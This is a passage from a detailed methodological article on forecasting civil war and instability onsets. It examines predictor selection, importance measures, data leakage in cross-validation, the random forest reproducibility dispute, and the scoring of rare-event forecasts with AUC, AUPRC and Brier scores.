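| + years of stability | 0.108 | 0.115 |
| + population change | 0.120 | 0.116 |

Income per person and life expectancy each predicted instability about as well as infant mortality when tested alone. They added little once infant mortality was in the model, because all three measure much the same thing. For instance, the correlation between infant mortality and life expectancy was −0.86.

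The case for stopping at three predictors is strong for the two-year model but weaker for the one-year model, where adding population change as a fourth raised the AUPRC from 0.108 to 0.120. Baillie and colleagues required a *p*-value below 0.001 to add a predictor, and their published averages and standard deviations imply one of about 0.0015 for population change. The *p*-value depends on the number of simulation rounds, and with 400 rounds and the same averages, population change would have passed. The choice of exactly three is therefore partly a product of the stopping rule, though the small gains from adding more are evidence that a short list of predictors performs nearly as well as a longer one.

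On forecasts made from 2000 to 2015, the three-predictor model had an AUPRC of 0.078 over one year and 0.084 over two, against chance levels of roughly 0.02 and 0.04. The lasso, which chose from the same candidates, did clearly worse over one year (0.038) and equally well over two (0.084), although it kept 11 predictors on average. It also chose a different set in each run. None of these scores is high, and the short list may match the longer one only because the whole pool of candidates contains limited information about onsets.

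Baillie and colleagues left out state-led discrimination, one of the four predictors in the PITF model, because its source had not updated the data since 2009. Its absence from their model is therefore not evidence that discrimination no longer predicts instability.

### How importance measures divide the credit

Machine-learning models have no single coefficient for each predictor, so researchers rank predictors with other measures. The simplest, permutation importance, is how much a model's accuracy falls after the researcher shuffles one predictor's values across the rows, which breaks their link with the outcome. A large fall means the model relied heavily on that predictor.

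This measure can mislead when predictors are correlated. Suppose that two columns, infant mortality and poverty, are identical, that each has a variance of 1, and that the outcome equals them exactly. One model uses only infant mortality, and another gives each column half the weight. Both forecast perfectly, but shuffling produces these mean squared errors:

| Model | Shuffle infant mortality | Shuffle poverty |
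|---|---|---|
| Infant mortality only | 2 | 0 |
| Half the weight on each | 0.5 | 0.5 |

In the model that uses only infant mortality, shuffling replaces each value with an unrelated one, and the difference between two unrelated values has a variance of 2. In the model that gives infant mortality half the weight, the error from shuffling is half as large, so its square is a quarter as large. Infant mortality therefore looks four times as important in the first model as in the second, although their forecasts are identical.

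A predictor's Shapley value, a measure from game theory, is instead the contribution it makes when added to the model, averaged over every possible order of adding the predictors. In the invented example, whichever column enters first explains all the variation and the other adds nothing, so each gets half the credit.

For the Central African Republic in 2002, Baillie and colleagues published an estimate for every combination of their three predictors, which makes a real calculation possible.

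| Predictors in the two-year model | Estimated risk |
|---|---|
| None | 5% |
| Type of government | 15% |
| Infant mortality | 9% |
| Years of stability | 5% |
| Type of government and infant mortality | 23% |
| Type of government and years of stability | 17% |
| Infant mortality and years of stability | 11% |
| All three | 30% |

Three predictors can be added to the model in six orders. Type of government adds 10 points in the two orders where it comes first, 19 in the two where it comes last, 14 when it comes straight after infant mortality, and 12 when it comes straight after years of stability. Its average is 14 points. The same calculation gives 8 points for infant mortality and 3 for years of stability, and the three averages add up to the 25 points between the 5% and 30% estimates. Removing each predictor in turn from the full model instead lowers the estimate by 19, 13 and 7 points,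 which add up to 39 because some of the increase is counted more than once.

The years-of-stability variable adds nothing on its own but adds 7 points when it is included after the other two predictors. Its apparent effect in this case depends on them, which is another reason to be cautious about the finding that long peace raises risk.

Calculating Shapley values in this way requires fitting a new model for every combination of predictors, which is impractical when there are dozens of them. The common SHAP software instead calculates each predictor's contribution to the forecasts of one fitted model, so its results can still depend on how that model divided weight among the predictors. *Global Automation Atlas* (2026), a study of countries' exposure to automation, compares several importance measures because permutation importance is sensitive to correlated predictors.

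Predictor rankings also vary with the model a researcher chooses to explain. *Shapley variable importance clouds for interpretable machine learning* (2021) examines medical data on which 350 models performed almost equally well. Averaging variable importance over all of them produced a different ranking from the best model alone. Conflict data have few onsets and overlapping predictors, so they probably allow at least as many models with nearly equal performance.

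Jetter and colleagues show how much the estimate for income, one of the best-established predictors of civil conflict, depends on which other predictors are included. In a regression with income alone, a 2.7-fold increase in a country's income per person was associated with a 15-percentage-point lower chance of conflict between 1992 and 2017. Adding infant mortality and political rights reduced the difference to 6 points, which was no longer statistically significant. Income and infant mortality had a correlation of −0.82, so the regression could not easily separate their associations with conflict. Poverty may still matter just as much, with its association split across several variables.

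### Differences between regions

The HSE team used CatBoost, a gradient-boosting algorithm designed for tables that mix numbers and categories. They gave it 43 predictors and fitted separate models for each region and type of uprising. The table shows some of the importance scores for armed uprisings. A dash means the team did not report the predictor as significant.

| Predictor of armed uprisings | Middle East | Sub-Saharan Africa | Asia |
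|---|---|---|---|
| Armed conflict in the previous year | 18.8 | 14.8 | 17.9 |
| Population | 5.4 | 3.1 | 5.8 |
| US financial aid | 3.2 | 3.7 | 4.3 |
| State capacity | 3.5 | 2.2 | — |
| Large youth population | 2.9 | 2.3 | — |

CatBoost normally scales its importance scores to add up to 100, so the average for 43 predictors is about 2.3. Past conflict scores far above that in every region. Most of the other predictors score close to the average, and their order could easily change with a different sample.

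The score for past conflict is also puzzling. The outcome is supposed to be the first year of an armed conflict, so the previous year's fighting can predict it only if that fighting belongs to a different conflict in the same country. This happens, in Myanmar and India for example, but such cases seem too few to explain why past conflict is such a dominant predictor. The outcome data may include some continuing conflicts miscoded as onsets.

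The regional differences were greater for unarmed uprisings. The predictors that stood out were population density and share of world trade in the Middle East, falling exports and the leader's time in office in sub-Saharan Africa, and falling exports and US aid in Asia. Corruption was significant in Asia and the Middle East but not in sub-Saharan Africa, where the researchers suggest it is too common to distinguish one country from another. In sub-Saharan Africa, the estimated risk peaked when a leader had been in power for 24 or 25 years. Few leaders last that long, so a handful of cases may account for the peak.

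Some regional variation is plausible, since an export slump should matter more to an economy that depends on trade. But a predictor can be significant in one region and not in another by chance, especially when the researchers split a small number of onsets among three models. To show a real difference, they would need to test whether the predictor's effect differs between regions.

Attinà, Carammia and Iacus (2022), in *Forecasting Change in Conflict Fatalities with Dynamic Elastic Net*, fitted a separate model to each of 35 countries, choosing from more than 700 variables to forecast changes in monthly deaths. In nine countries the algorithm did not converge, and they used a historical average instead. The selected predictors differed across the other 26, which Attinà and colleagues interpret as different drivers of conflict. However, the lasso in Baillie and colleagues' study chose different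 predictors from run to run for the same set of countries, so the selections could differ even if the drivers were the same.

### Why a high rank is not evidence of a cause

US financial aid was the strongest economic predictor of armed uprisings in all three regions. The HSE team points out that the United States sends money to fragile countries and that aid to Afghanistan rose when the fighting escalated. In such cases the aid is a response to the danger, so its predictive power doesn't imply that cutting it would prevent civil war. Falling harvests and exports can also be results of war, which destroys crops and closes trade routes.

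Lagging the predictors by a year, as the HSE team did, only partly solves this problem. Donors, traders and farmers often see trouble coming, and a conflict may continue at a low level for years before it reaches 25 deaths.

Human rights conditions were by far the most important predictor of armed campaigns in Pinckney and RezaeeDaryakenari's boosting model. Abuses may well drive people to rebel, but governments also commit more of them during civil wars, and the model's outcome includes campaigns that began years earlier. Either explanation would produce a high importance score.

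Forecasts can easily turn into advice. Baillie and colleagues say they are not claiming that infant mortality or years of stability have a causal effect. Yet they also suggest, from the model's alternative scenarios for Côte d'Ivoire in 2000, that encouraging partial democracy would have helped. Changing the country's government from autocracy to partial democracy lowers its estimated risk from 10% to 5%, but changing it to factional democracy raises the risk to 31%. The model does not estimate how likely a reform is to produce one rather than the other, and it compares countries that already had these governments instead of following the effects of a reform.

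### Where instability begins, and when

The main limitation of structural predictors is that they reveal little about timing, and some theories of civil war share this limitation. Van der Maat (2018) criticises researchers who attribute timing to random shocks, because this implies that "where civil war can occur, it will occur eventually".

Beger and colleagues built the difference between place and timing into their model. It estimates the probability that a country is at risk at all, then the chance of a leadership change in a given month if it is:

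monthly risk = probability of being at risk × monthly chance if at risk

Suppose a poor autocracy has a 90% probability of being at risk of instability and a rich democracy has a 5% probability. If an at-risk country has a 1% chance of instability each month, the two countries' monthly risks are 0.9% and 0.05%. A wave of protest that triples the 1% chance raises them to 2.7% and 0.15%. The same protests add far more risk in the autocracy, and the month in which they happened could not be identified from the structural predictors alone.

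Beger and colleagues assigned variables to the at-risk or timing part of their model by comparing how much each one varied between countries and within them over time. Income per person varies mostly between countries, so it went into the at-risk part, while counts of protests and clashes went into the timing part. In the public discontent model, Thailand's estimated probability of being at risk stayed at 1 throughout, and all the movement in its forecast came from the timing variables. This partly reflects the design, because the researchers had kept slow-changing variables out of the timing part. But a variable that hardly changes from month to month could not have contributed much to that part anyway.

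Faster data close only some of the gap. Pinckney and RezaeeDaryakenari distinguish the political tensions that build up before an uprising, which yearly event counts can partly capture, from the incident that sets it off. They doubt that any dataset will record such triggers consistently across countries. The Tunisian uprising, for example, began after a street vendor, Mohamed Bouazizi, set himself on fire in December 2010.

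Structural characteristics may not help much in predicting severity either. *Common indicators hurt armed conflict prediction* (2025) groups conflicts into types that differ mainly in demography, infrastructure, economics and geography. Knowing a conflict's type barely reduced uncertainty about how intense it would become.

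## Splitting the data so that the test resembles forecasting

Structural predictors barely change from one year to the next, so two rows for the same country can be almost identical. Predicting held-out rows can therefore be much easier than making a real forecast. The difference depends on how the researcher divides the table into training and test data.

### Four ways to split the table

In random cross-validation, the computer divides the rows at random into equal parts, or folds, usually ten. It trains the model on nine folds, scores it on the tenth, and repeats until it has tested on every fold. A split by country keeps all the rows of some countries for testing. A single cut in time puts the years up to a chosen date in the training data and the later years in the test data. With a moving cut, the researcher tests the model on the first year after the cut, adds that year to the training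 data, refits the model and repeats.

The rows below are invented. Country A has an onset in 2012, so its rows for 2010 and 2011 both have a 1.

| Row | Infant deaths per 1,000 births | Onset in the next two years | Random split | Split by country | Cut after 2009 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, 2009 | 82 | 0 | Training | Test | Training |
| A, 2010 | 79 | 1 | Test | Test | Test |
| A, 2011 | 78 | 1 | Training | Test | Test |
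| B, 2009 | 6 | 0 | Training | Training | Training |
| B, 2010 | 6 | 0 | Training | Training | Test |
| B, 2011 | 5 | 0 | Test | Training | Test |

In the random split, Country A's 2009 and 2011 rows are in the training data and its 2010 row is in the test data. The 2010 row is most similar to the 2011 row, which records the same onset. A decision tree can get 2010 right by treating it like 2011, but a forecaster in 2010 would not have had the 2011 row. Such overlaps are normal with ten folds, because each neighbouring year has about a 90% chance of being in the training data. About 81% of test rows will have both neighbouring years there, and 99% will have at least one.

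A split by country prevents this, but the training data still include later years from other countries. Suppose Egypt's 2011 uprising is in the training data and Tunisia's is in the test data. A model with a column for the year can then learn that 2011 was a year of uprisings, which no forecaster could have known in 2010.

The cut after 2009 comes closest to forecasting. It still leaks a little, because the two-year outcome in the 2009 rows was not complete until the end of 2011. Leaving a gap the length of the outcome window between the training and test years solves this.

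| Split | What a good score supports |
|---|---|
| Random | The model can fill in missing years when it has the years around them |
| By country | Patterns found in some countries also hold in others over the same period |
| Single cut | A model fitted at that date would have forecast the following years well |
| Moving cut | A model refitted every year would have forecast well throughout the test period |

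Only the two cuts in time support a claim about forecasting. *Toward a new generation of conflict prediction* (Ward and colleagues, 2013) used a single cut, fitting a model to data up to 1999 and forecasting civil war onsets from 2000 to 2009. This design tests the model on only one stretch of history, and a different cut date might give a different result. The PITF team and V-Dem both used a moving cut, which makes the results depend less on any one date.

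The VIEWS system splits the data by date and uses a separate model for each forecast horizon. In Hegre and colleagues (2020), it uses data up to December 2015 to forecast each of the 36 months from January 2016 to December 2018. One model forecasts one month ahead, another forecasts two months ahead, and so on. Hegre and colleagues also divide their data into three parts, which lets them fit models on one set of years, choose between them on another, and score the result on years used in neither step.

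Random folds have one advantage, which is that every onset gets used in a test. In the civil war dataset behind the dispute described below, they give 116 test onsets, while splitting the data at 1988 leaves 29.

### How the answer gets into the test

Splitting by time does not stop every kind of leakage. *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) collected reviews that had found leakage in 294 papers across 17 fields. The project's web page at Princeton University, *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, listed 648 papers in 30 fields by May 2024. The true number is probably higher, because most of the original reviewers read only the papers, not the code.

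A common error is to impute (fill in) missing values before splitting the table. Imputation software often uses every column, including the outcome, so it may fill a gap in a war year with a value typical of war years, which reveals the outcome to the model. Kapoor and Narayanan demonstrate this with a simulation in their 2022 preprint. They created 2,000 rows, half of them with an onset, and a single predictor that was only slightly higher in the onset rows. Even the best possible rule would classify only about 69% of these rows correctly. They then deleted up to 95% of the predictor's values and imputed the training and test rows together. The more values they deleted, the more accurate a random forest appeared to be. Its accuracy should have fallen towards 50%, since a model with almost no data can only guess.

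Selecting predictors on all the data causes a similar problem. If none of 400 candidate predictors has any real link with onsets, about 20 will still be significant at the 5% level by chance. A researcher who picks those 20 using every year has used the test years to choose the model's predictors, so the model will do well on those years. Researchers can avoid this by selecting predictors using only the training data, as Baillie and colleagues did and the PITF team did not.

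A proxy is a column that records the outcome under another name. Kaufman, Kraft and Sen (2019) used boosted trees (AdaBoost) to predict civil war and classified 99.0% of country-years correctly, but their predictors included counts of wars in progress from three other datasets. Kapoor and Narayanan removed the proxies and used the previous year's values for predictors that a war can change quickly, such as income. Accuracy fell to 97.4%. Predicting that every country would stay at war or at peace, as it had been the year before, was right 97.5% of the time, because the outcome was ongoing war rather than onset.

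Late and revised data can cause leakage even when the data are carefully split by year, because each row is labeled with the year its figures describe rather than the year they were published. To avoid this, researchers have to split the data by publication date, which is possible only if someone kept earlier versions of the files.

The last problem comes from tuning. Most machine-learning methods have settings, such as the number of columns that a random forest considers at each split, and modellers try many combinations and keep the best. Suppose 20 combinations all have a true AUC of 0.70, and their measured scores vary independently by chance with a standard deviation of 0.03. The best of the 20 will score about 0.76 on average, so reporting that score as the model's performance overstates it by about 0.06. Nested cross-validation avoids this by using an inner set of folds to choose the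 settings and an outer set to score the result.

In *How Cross-Validation Can Go Wrong and What to Do About it*, Neunhoeffer and Sternberg tested several such errors on pure noise. They generated 2,000 rows with a 5% event rate and 90 predictors unrelated to the outcome, so no model could have a true AUC above 0.5 or a true AUPRC above 0.05. Correct cross-validation gave scores close to these values. When they discarded non-events to balance the data before making the folds, every score was too high, partly because random guessing gives an AUPRC of about 0.5 when half the rows in a test fold are events. Tuning a model and then scoring it on its own training data was even more misleading, but the same model scored close to chance on 500 held-out rows.

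### The random forest dispute

Muchlinski, Siroky and colleagues made the best-known claim for machine learning in this field in 2016, in *Comparing Random Forest with Logistic Regression for Predicting Class-Imbalanced Civil War Onset*. They used a dataset by Hegre and Sambanis with 7,140 country-years from 1945 to 2000, 116 of which had a civil war onset. Their random forest, with about 90 predictors, had a cross-validated AUC of 0.91, compared with 0.77 to 0.82 for three leading logistic regression models. Muchlinski and colleagues also reported a test on African countries after 2000, in which the forest identified nine of 20 onsets and the logistic models identified none.

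Wang (2018) found the first error by looking at a graph in the article by Muchlinski and colleagues. The comment has the same title as the article, *Comparing Random Forest with Logistic Regression for Predicting Class-Imbalanced Civil War Onset*. The area under the published curve was clearly larger than the reported 0.91, and was actually 0.97. Muchlinski and colleagues had used cross-validation to tune the forest, but then retrained it on the whole dataset and plotted its performance on the same data. With cross-validated forecasts, the forest missed many more wars than the article had suggested. Its average forecast probability of onset was 33.6%, although only 1.6% of country-years had an onset.

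Wang nevertheless accepted the main claim. The cross-validated AUC of 0.91 was correct, and two boosting methods reached 0.94.

Neunhoeffer and Sternberg were much more critical. They retrained the forest on data up to 1989 and tested it on 1990 to 2000. Its AUPRC was 0.43 on the training data but only 0.07 on the test data. That is still about four times the chance level, given an event rate of around 1.6%, but far below the performance reported in the article.

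They also found that the posted code did not carry out the African test. It drew 737 probabilities at random from the forest's forecasts for its own training data and compared them with the later African outcomes. Wang pointed out the same problem, as did Heuberger (2019) in *Insufficiencies in Data Material*, after going through the code line by line for the journal that had published the article. The output file had no country names and contained 21 onsets, while the published table listed 19 countries, so nobody could trace the table back to the file.

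In *Seeing the Forest through the Trees*, Muchlinski, Siroky and colleagues (2019) admitted that two of their figures were wrong. They said they had carried out the African test, but a member of the team had posted the wrong code and data and later lost parts of the originals. They rebuilt the test from scratch and got similar but not identical results, because the imputation and the random forest both involve chance.

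They also objected to splitting the data at 1989 because the end of the Cold War changed the global pattern of civil war. That is a reasonable explanation for a low score, but it doesn't justify ignoring the score, because a forecaster in 1989 would have faced exactly that change and forecasters today cannot rule out another one. Reporting results for several split dates would have been a fairer response.

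Muchlinski and colleagues stood by their conclusion, citing Wang's comment and an article by Colaresi and Mahmood (2017), who had split their data at 1989 and still found that random forests did much better than logistic regression. Neither was independent evidence, because both used a dataset whose missing values Muchlinski and colleagues had already filled in. Nobody in the exchange had checked how they did this.

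### The 2023 reanalysis

Kapoor and Narayanan collected 124 papers on predicting civil war published from 2016 to May 2021. Fifteen of them made such predictions and tested them on separate data, and 12 of those 15 shared their full code and data. Kapoor and Narayanan found errors in four of the 12, the only four that claimed complex models were better than logistic regression.

The table compares the best complex model in each paper with the best logistic regression, including penalised versions.

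| Study | Cause of leakage | Measure | Published scores (complex, logistic) | Corrected scores (complex, logistic) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muchlinski and colleagues | Imputed training and test data together | AUC | 0.94, 0.90 | 0.64, 0.68 |
| Colaresi and Mahmood | Reused the imputed dataset | AUC | 0.91, 0.77 | 0.75, 0.79 |
| Wang | Reused the imputed dataset | AUC | 0.94, 0.80 | 0.82, 0.81 |
| Kaufman, Kraft and Sen | Used proxies for the outcome | Accuracy | 0.990, 0.987 | 0.974, 0.975 |

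In Wang's paper, the gap between the best complex model and the best logistic regression fell from 0.14 to 0.01. In the other three papers, the complex model no longer outperformed logistic regression.

The African test data in the first row of the table were missing more than 95% of their values, and 70 of the 90 predictors were entirely blank. The published article did not mention this. Muchlinski and colleagues had imputed these data together with the training data and had included the outcome as one of the columns. The software had therefore generated most of the test values using the outcomes that the models were supposed to predict.

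The original dataset had a milder version of the same problem. It was missing 17.4% of its values, including about half of those for agricultural exports as a share of GDP, the forest's most important predictor. The imputed values for war years and peace years fell into separate ranges, although the real values overlapped heavily. A random forest can isolate a narrow range of values containing mostly peace years, so the leakage helped it more than the logistic models. The imputed dataset also recorded peace in 777 country-years for which the original had no outcome.

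Kapoor and Narayanan also compared random folds with a split by time, after correcting the imputation in Wang's data. The first three models below are logistic regressions, and the other three combine many decision trees.

| Model | AUC, random folds | AUC, cut at 1988 |
|---|---|---|
| Fearon and Laitin | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Collier and Hoeffler | 0.72 | 0.77 |
| Hegre and Sambanis | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| Random forest | 0.78 | 0.73 |
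| AdaBoost | 0.82 | 0.77 |
| Gradient boosting | 0.81 | 0.75 |

The tree-based models lost five or six points when the data were split by time, while none of the logistic models lost more than one. One would expect this if the trees relied on neighbouring years from the same country. But some of the difference may be due to chance, because the two tests cover different onsets and the later period has few of them.

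### What the reanalysis leaves open

Kapoor and Narayanan could only check papers with shared code and data, so they left out three of the 15 eligible papers. Nobody knows whether the results of those three would hold up under the same checks. If researchers who share their code are more careful than those who don't, errors may be more common in the papers left out.

The match between errors and claims is also weaker evidence than "exactly four out of four" suggests. Three of the four papers used data that Muchlinski and colleagues had imputed, so their failures are not independent. Two mistakes, one with imputation and one with proxies, account for most of the result.

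The corrected scores also do not show that random forests are worse than logistic regression. The corrected African test still relies on data that are 95% missing, and Kapoor and Narayanan say they do not endorse using such data. In the other comparisons, the differences are small and there are few onsets. The safest conclusion is that these four papers provide no good evidence that complex models forecast civil war better. Similarly, according to Princeton University's project page, a failure to reproduce a result does not make the original claim false.

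The corrected comparisons also cover a narrow range of data, mostly yearly structural predictors and about a hundred onsets, so they do not rule out gains from news reports or monthly data. Chadefaux and Schincariol (2025) provide some separate support for simple models. They found that, across several countries, models using only the recent history of violence matched or outperformed more complex ones, and that structural predictors often added little or made forecasts worse. But models that use only recent violence have little information to draw on in a country that has been peaceful for decades.

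Neunhoeffer and Sternberg found the errors only when they read the article and the code side by side. Kapoor and Narayanan write that none of the errors they found in four papers could have been caught from the text alone. They propose that researchers answer 21 questions about how they separated their data and why each predictor is legitimate. The answers would make errors easier to spot, but readers would still need the code to check the answers.

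### Eleven onsets in a test

Even a test with no leakage can include too few onsets to show reliably which model forecasts better. In *Forecasting Civil Wars*, Blair and Sambanis (2020) built a model from theories of how conflicts escalate, using data on political events instead of yearly country characteristics. They reported that it forecast onsets over one and six months better than several alternatives less closely tied to theory, but the test data had only 11 onsets in 15,744 rows.

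Kapoor and Narayanan estimated the uncertainty with a bootstrap, repeatedly drawing a new test set at random, with replacement, from the original one and recalculating the AUC. For a reported AUC of 0.85, the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.66 to 0.95, which covers both mediocre and excellent performance. That interval is for one-month forecasts, but Blair and Sambanis reported 0.82 for one month and 0.85 for six, so it is unclear which forecast the 0.85 belongs to. This makes little difference, because the six-month interval, from 0.64 to 0.93, is just as wide.

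The interval is wide because the AUC is an average of only 11 numbers, one for each onset. Each number is the share of the other rows that received a lower risk score than that onset. Moving one onset from the top of the ranking to the bottom would lower the AUC by 1/11, or 0.09. The theory-based model led one of its rivals by 0.03, a lead that would disappear if a single onset moved about a third of the way down the ranking. The thousands of peaceful rows barely reduce this uncertainty. Halving the width of the interval would require about 44 onsets, which would take 15 to 22 years at the two or three a year that Goldstone and colleagues counted worldwide.

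Overlapping intervals do not show that two models are equally good, because both are tested on the same onsets and may predict the same ones poorly. Kapoor and Narayanan therefore tested the differences directly. In the one-month forecasts, the theory-based model scored higher than four alternatives, but none of the differences was significant (*p*-values from 0.14 to 0.34). Nine of the 12 papers in their review reported no significance tests or measures of uncertainty when comparing models.

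Beger, Morgan and Ward (2021), in *Reassessing the Role of Theory and Machine Learning in Forecasting Civil Conflict*, argued that the theory-based model was worse than several of the alternatives. They found that Blair and Sambanis had set up two of the structural models incorrectly and had scored the forecasts for the first half of 2016 against ongoing wars instead of onsets. They objected mainly to calculating the AUC from smoothed curves. With 11 onsets, the ordinary curve rises in at most 11 steps. Smoothing replaces it with a continuous curve, assuming that the scores, suitably transformed, follow a bell-shaped distribution.

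In *Is Theory Useful for Conflict Prediction?*, Blair and Sambanis (2021) replied that the criticisms were misguided or inconsequential and that all of their critics' conclusions depended on the choice not to smooth. They reported further tests in which their model did as well as or better than the alternatives.

The unsmoothed curve is the better choice for a headline result, because its area is the share of pairs that the model ranked correctly and requires no assumption about the distribution of scores. But the disagreement is more informative than either ranking, because the data cannot show which model is better if the winner depends on how one draws a line through 11 points. Predictive Heuristics' *Prediction versus Explanation?* (2013) describes an even smaller test, covering a period in which only four civil wars began. The model had correctly classified 199 of 286 past onsets, with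 only 33 false alarms. In the test period, it gave Senegal a risk of about one in four the month before war broke out there, and never put Nigeria, Syria or Libya above about one in ten. Those scores are disappointing, but four wars are too few to show how much the model's accuracy had fallen.

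## Scoring forecasts of rare events

A forecaster can score the same set of forecasts in several ways and get very different results. Goldstone and colleagues' test on the years 1995 to 2004 is a good example because four numbers summarize its results. They flagged a country if it was in the top fifth of that year's risk ranking.

| | Onset | No onset | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged (top fifth) | 18 | 233 | 251 |
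| Not flagged | 3 | 992 | 995 |
| Total | 21 | 1,225 | 1,246 |

### Accuracy, recall and precision

Recall, the share of onsets that the model flagged, is 18/21, or 86%. Precision, the share of flagged cases in which an onset followed, is 18/251, or 7%. The base rate is 21/1,246, or 1.7%. Accuracy, the share of all cases that the model classified correctly, is (18 + 992)/1,246, or 81%.

A forecast of stability for every country in every year would have been right 1,225 times out of 1,246. Its accuracy of 98% is well above the model's 81%, even though it misses every crisis. Beger and colleagues call this the accuracy paradox. In their monthly data on irregular leadership changes, always forecasting no change is right 99.8% of the time. They report an accuracy of 98.8% for their own model at a cut-off that catches half of the changes, but their published counts give 91.4%.

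The PITF model's best-known figure, an accuracy of over 80%, is easily mistaken for the share of its warnings that come true. That share, called precision, was about 60% in the matched sample, where the model flagged about 94 of 117 onsets and 64 of 351 controls. In the test on all countries, the model flagged almost the same shares of onsets and stable cases, but its precision was only 7% because onsets made up less than 2% of the cases, compared with a quarter of the sample.

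A precision of 7% is more than four times the base rate. Onsets followed in only 0.3% of the country-years that the model did not flag. Because the model flagged the top fifth of country-years, 251 cases, and there were only 21 onsets, even a perfect ranking could not have exceeded a precision of 8.4%. The model flagged about 25 countries a year, and instability began in about two of them.

Precision also depends on how close to an event a warning must be to count as correct. At a stricter cut-off, Beger and colleagues' model flagged 81 country-months, and a leadership change happened in four of them, a precision of 4.9%. Another 38 were within six months of a change, and counting those as correct raises precision to 52%. This count is lenient, because several warnings can count as correct for the same event, and some may have come after it. Forecasters should choose the time window before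 seeing the results.

### AUC and AUPRC

Recall and precision both change with the cut-off. Ward and colleagues published results for four cut-offs in their 2013 study of civil war onsets, and the last two columns below are calculated from those results.

| Flag if risk is above | Onsets caught (of 33) | False alarms | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 0 | 6% | 100% |
| 30% | 3 | 26 | 9% | 10% |
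| 10% | 15 | 256 | 45% | 6% |
| 5% | 21 | 508 | 64% | 4% |

AUPRC and AUC each summarize a model's performance across all possible cut-offs in one number. *Resolving power* (2023) describes AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, as the average precision over all levels of recall. AUC is the area under the curve that plots recall against the share of non-events the model wrongly flags.

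The published results for the PITF test are detailed enough to estimate its AUC. The table below treats the ten yearly rankings as one and assumes that onsets fell, on average, in the middle of their group.

| Risk group | Onsets | Stable cases ranked lower |
|---|---|---|
| Top tenth | 14 | 95% |
| Second tenth | 4 | 86% |
| Second fifth | 1 | 71% |
| Third fifth | 2 | 51% |
| Bottom two fifths | 0 | – |

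The average over the 21 onsets is 0.88, so the model would rank an onset above a stable case about 88% of the time. That is a good ranking, but it gives little idea of how many false alarms to expect. The model flagged 19% of the 1,225 stable cases, which amounts to 233 false alarms, or 13 for every onset it caught. Similarly, Beger and colleagues' combined model had an AUC of 0.84 in its final test, but a precision of 7% and a recall of 25% at their chosen cut-off.

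AUPRC makes the false alarms visible, but it can't be compared directly with AUC. Its chance level is the share of positive cases in the data, as *Precision-Recall Curve (PRC) Classification Trees* (2020) explains, whereas the chance level for AUC is 0.5. Baillie and colleagues reported an AUPRC of 0.108 for their one-year model, more than five times the chance level given a base rate of 2.0%. Averaged over all levels of recall, about 11 in every 100 flagged cases were real onsets, compared with 2 in 100 for random guessing.

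Relative to chance, Baillie and colleagues' two-year model was clearly weaker than their one-year model, although its AUPRC was slightly higher, at 0.115, and they describe its predictive power as slightly better. An onset is about twice as likely in two years as in one, so the chance level for the two-year model is 0.04 to 0.05, and the model scored two to three times that. Comparing AUPRC scores from datasets with different base rates is misleading for the same reason.

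AUPRC also depends heavily on a few cases at the top of the ranking. If the highest-ranked onset in the PITF test were in second place, behind a stable country, swapping the two would raise the AUPRC by 0.024, which is more than the chance level. Moving the 18th-highest onset from place 251 to 250 would raise it by only about 0.00001. Either change would raise the AUC by 0.00004.

This is why the published PITF groups narrow down the AUC much better than the AUPRC. Whatever the order within each group, the AUC must be between 0.83 and 0.94. The AUPRC could be from 0.06, if the onsets were at the bottom of their groups, to 0.70, if they were at the top. It would be about 0.11 if the onsets were spread evenly within their groups.

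Cranmer and Desmarais argue that AUC is generally unsuitable for rare events because it gives as much weight to predicting non-events as to predicting events. Baillie and colleagues chose AUPRC for a similar reason. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024) reject this general rule in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*. They prove that AUC weights all false alarms equally, while AUPRC gives more weight to those near the top of the ranking. They recommend AUPRC when false alarms have serious consequences and only the top cases will get attention, and AUC when missed events have serious consequences or the use is unknown, however rare the event is.

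McDermott and colleagues have the better argument about choosing between models. Two of the three onsets that the PITF model missed were in the middle fifth of the ranking. If a better model had moved them up to just below the top fifth, the AUC would have risen by about 0.03 and the AUPRC by only about 0.004. A government worried about being surprised would care about that improvement. Cranmer and Desmarais are right, though, that a high AUC can make warnings seem more useful than they will be.

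Relying on AUPRC may also favour some regions over others. McDermott and colleagues simulated two groups with event rates of 5% and 1% and repeatedly made the change that most improved the overall score. Using AUC improved the ranking in both groups, while using AUPRC improved it mainly in the group with more events and, in one version of the experiment, made it worse in the other group. Their tests on real data gave mixed results where the groups' event rates were similar. Instability is much more common in some regions than in others, so a forecaster who selects models by AUPRC should also check the ranking within each region.

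### The Brier score

Neither AUC nor AUPRC depends on the probabilities themselves, only on their order. Halving every forecast would leave both scores unchanged. The Brier score measures the probabilities directly:

Brier score = (1/*n*) Σ(*p*ᵢ − *y*ᵢ)²

Here *p*ᵢ is the forecast probability for case *i*, *y*ᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, and *n* is the number of cases. Lower scores are better. Hoessly (2025) explains in *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* that the score is strictly proper, meaning that forecasters get the best expected score only by giving the true probabilities, without exaggerating or hedging.

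A forecaster who forecast the base rate of 1.7% for every country-year in the PITF test would have a Brier score of 0.0169 × 0.9831, or 0.0166. Brier scores run from 0 (best) to 1 (worst), and any constant forecast near the base rate scores close to 0 when events are rare. For an event with a base rate of 10%, the same kind of forecast scores 0.09. A Brier score is therefore informative only when compared with another forecast's score on the same cases.

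Suppose the forecaster used the PITF ranking and gave each group its observed rate, 7.2% for flagged cases and 0.3% for the rest. The Brier score would be 0.0158, an improvement of about 5%. The table shows the source of the improvement.

| Cases | Number | Squared error, 1.7% for all | Squared error, two groups | Change in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Onsets, flagged | 18 | 0.967 | 0.862 | −1.89 |
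| Onsets, not flagged | 3 | 0.967 | 0.994 | +0.08 |
| Stable, flagged | 233 | 0.0003 | 0.0051 | +1.13 |
| Stable, not flagged | 992 | 0.0003 | 0.00001 | −0.27 |

The total squared error falls by 0.95, from 20.65 to 19.70. False alarms cancel more than half of the gain from the 18 flagged onsets. That gain is small because a forecast of 0.07 is still far from 1, the value assigned to an onset.

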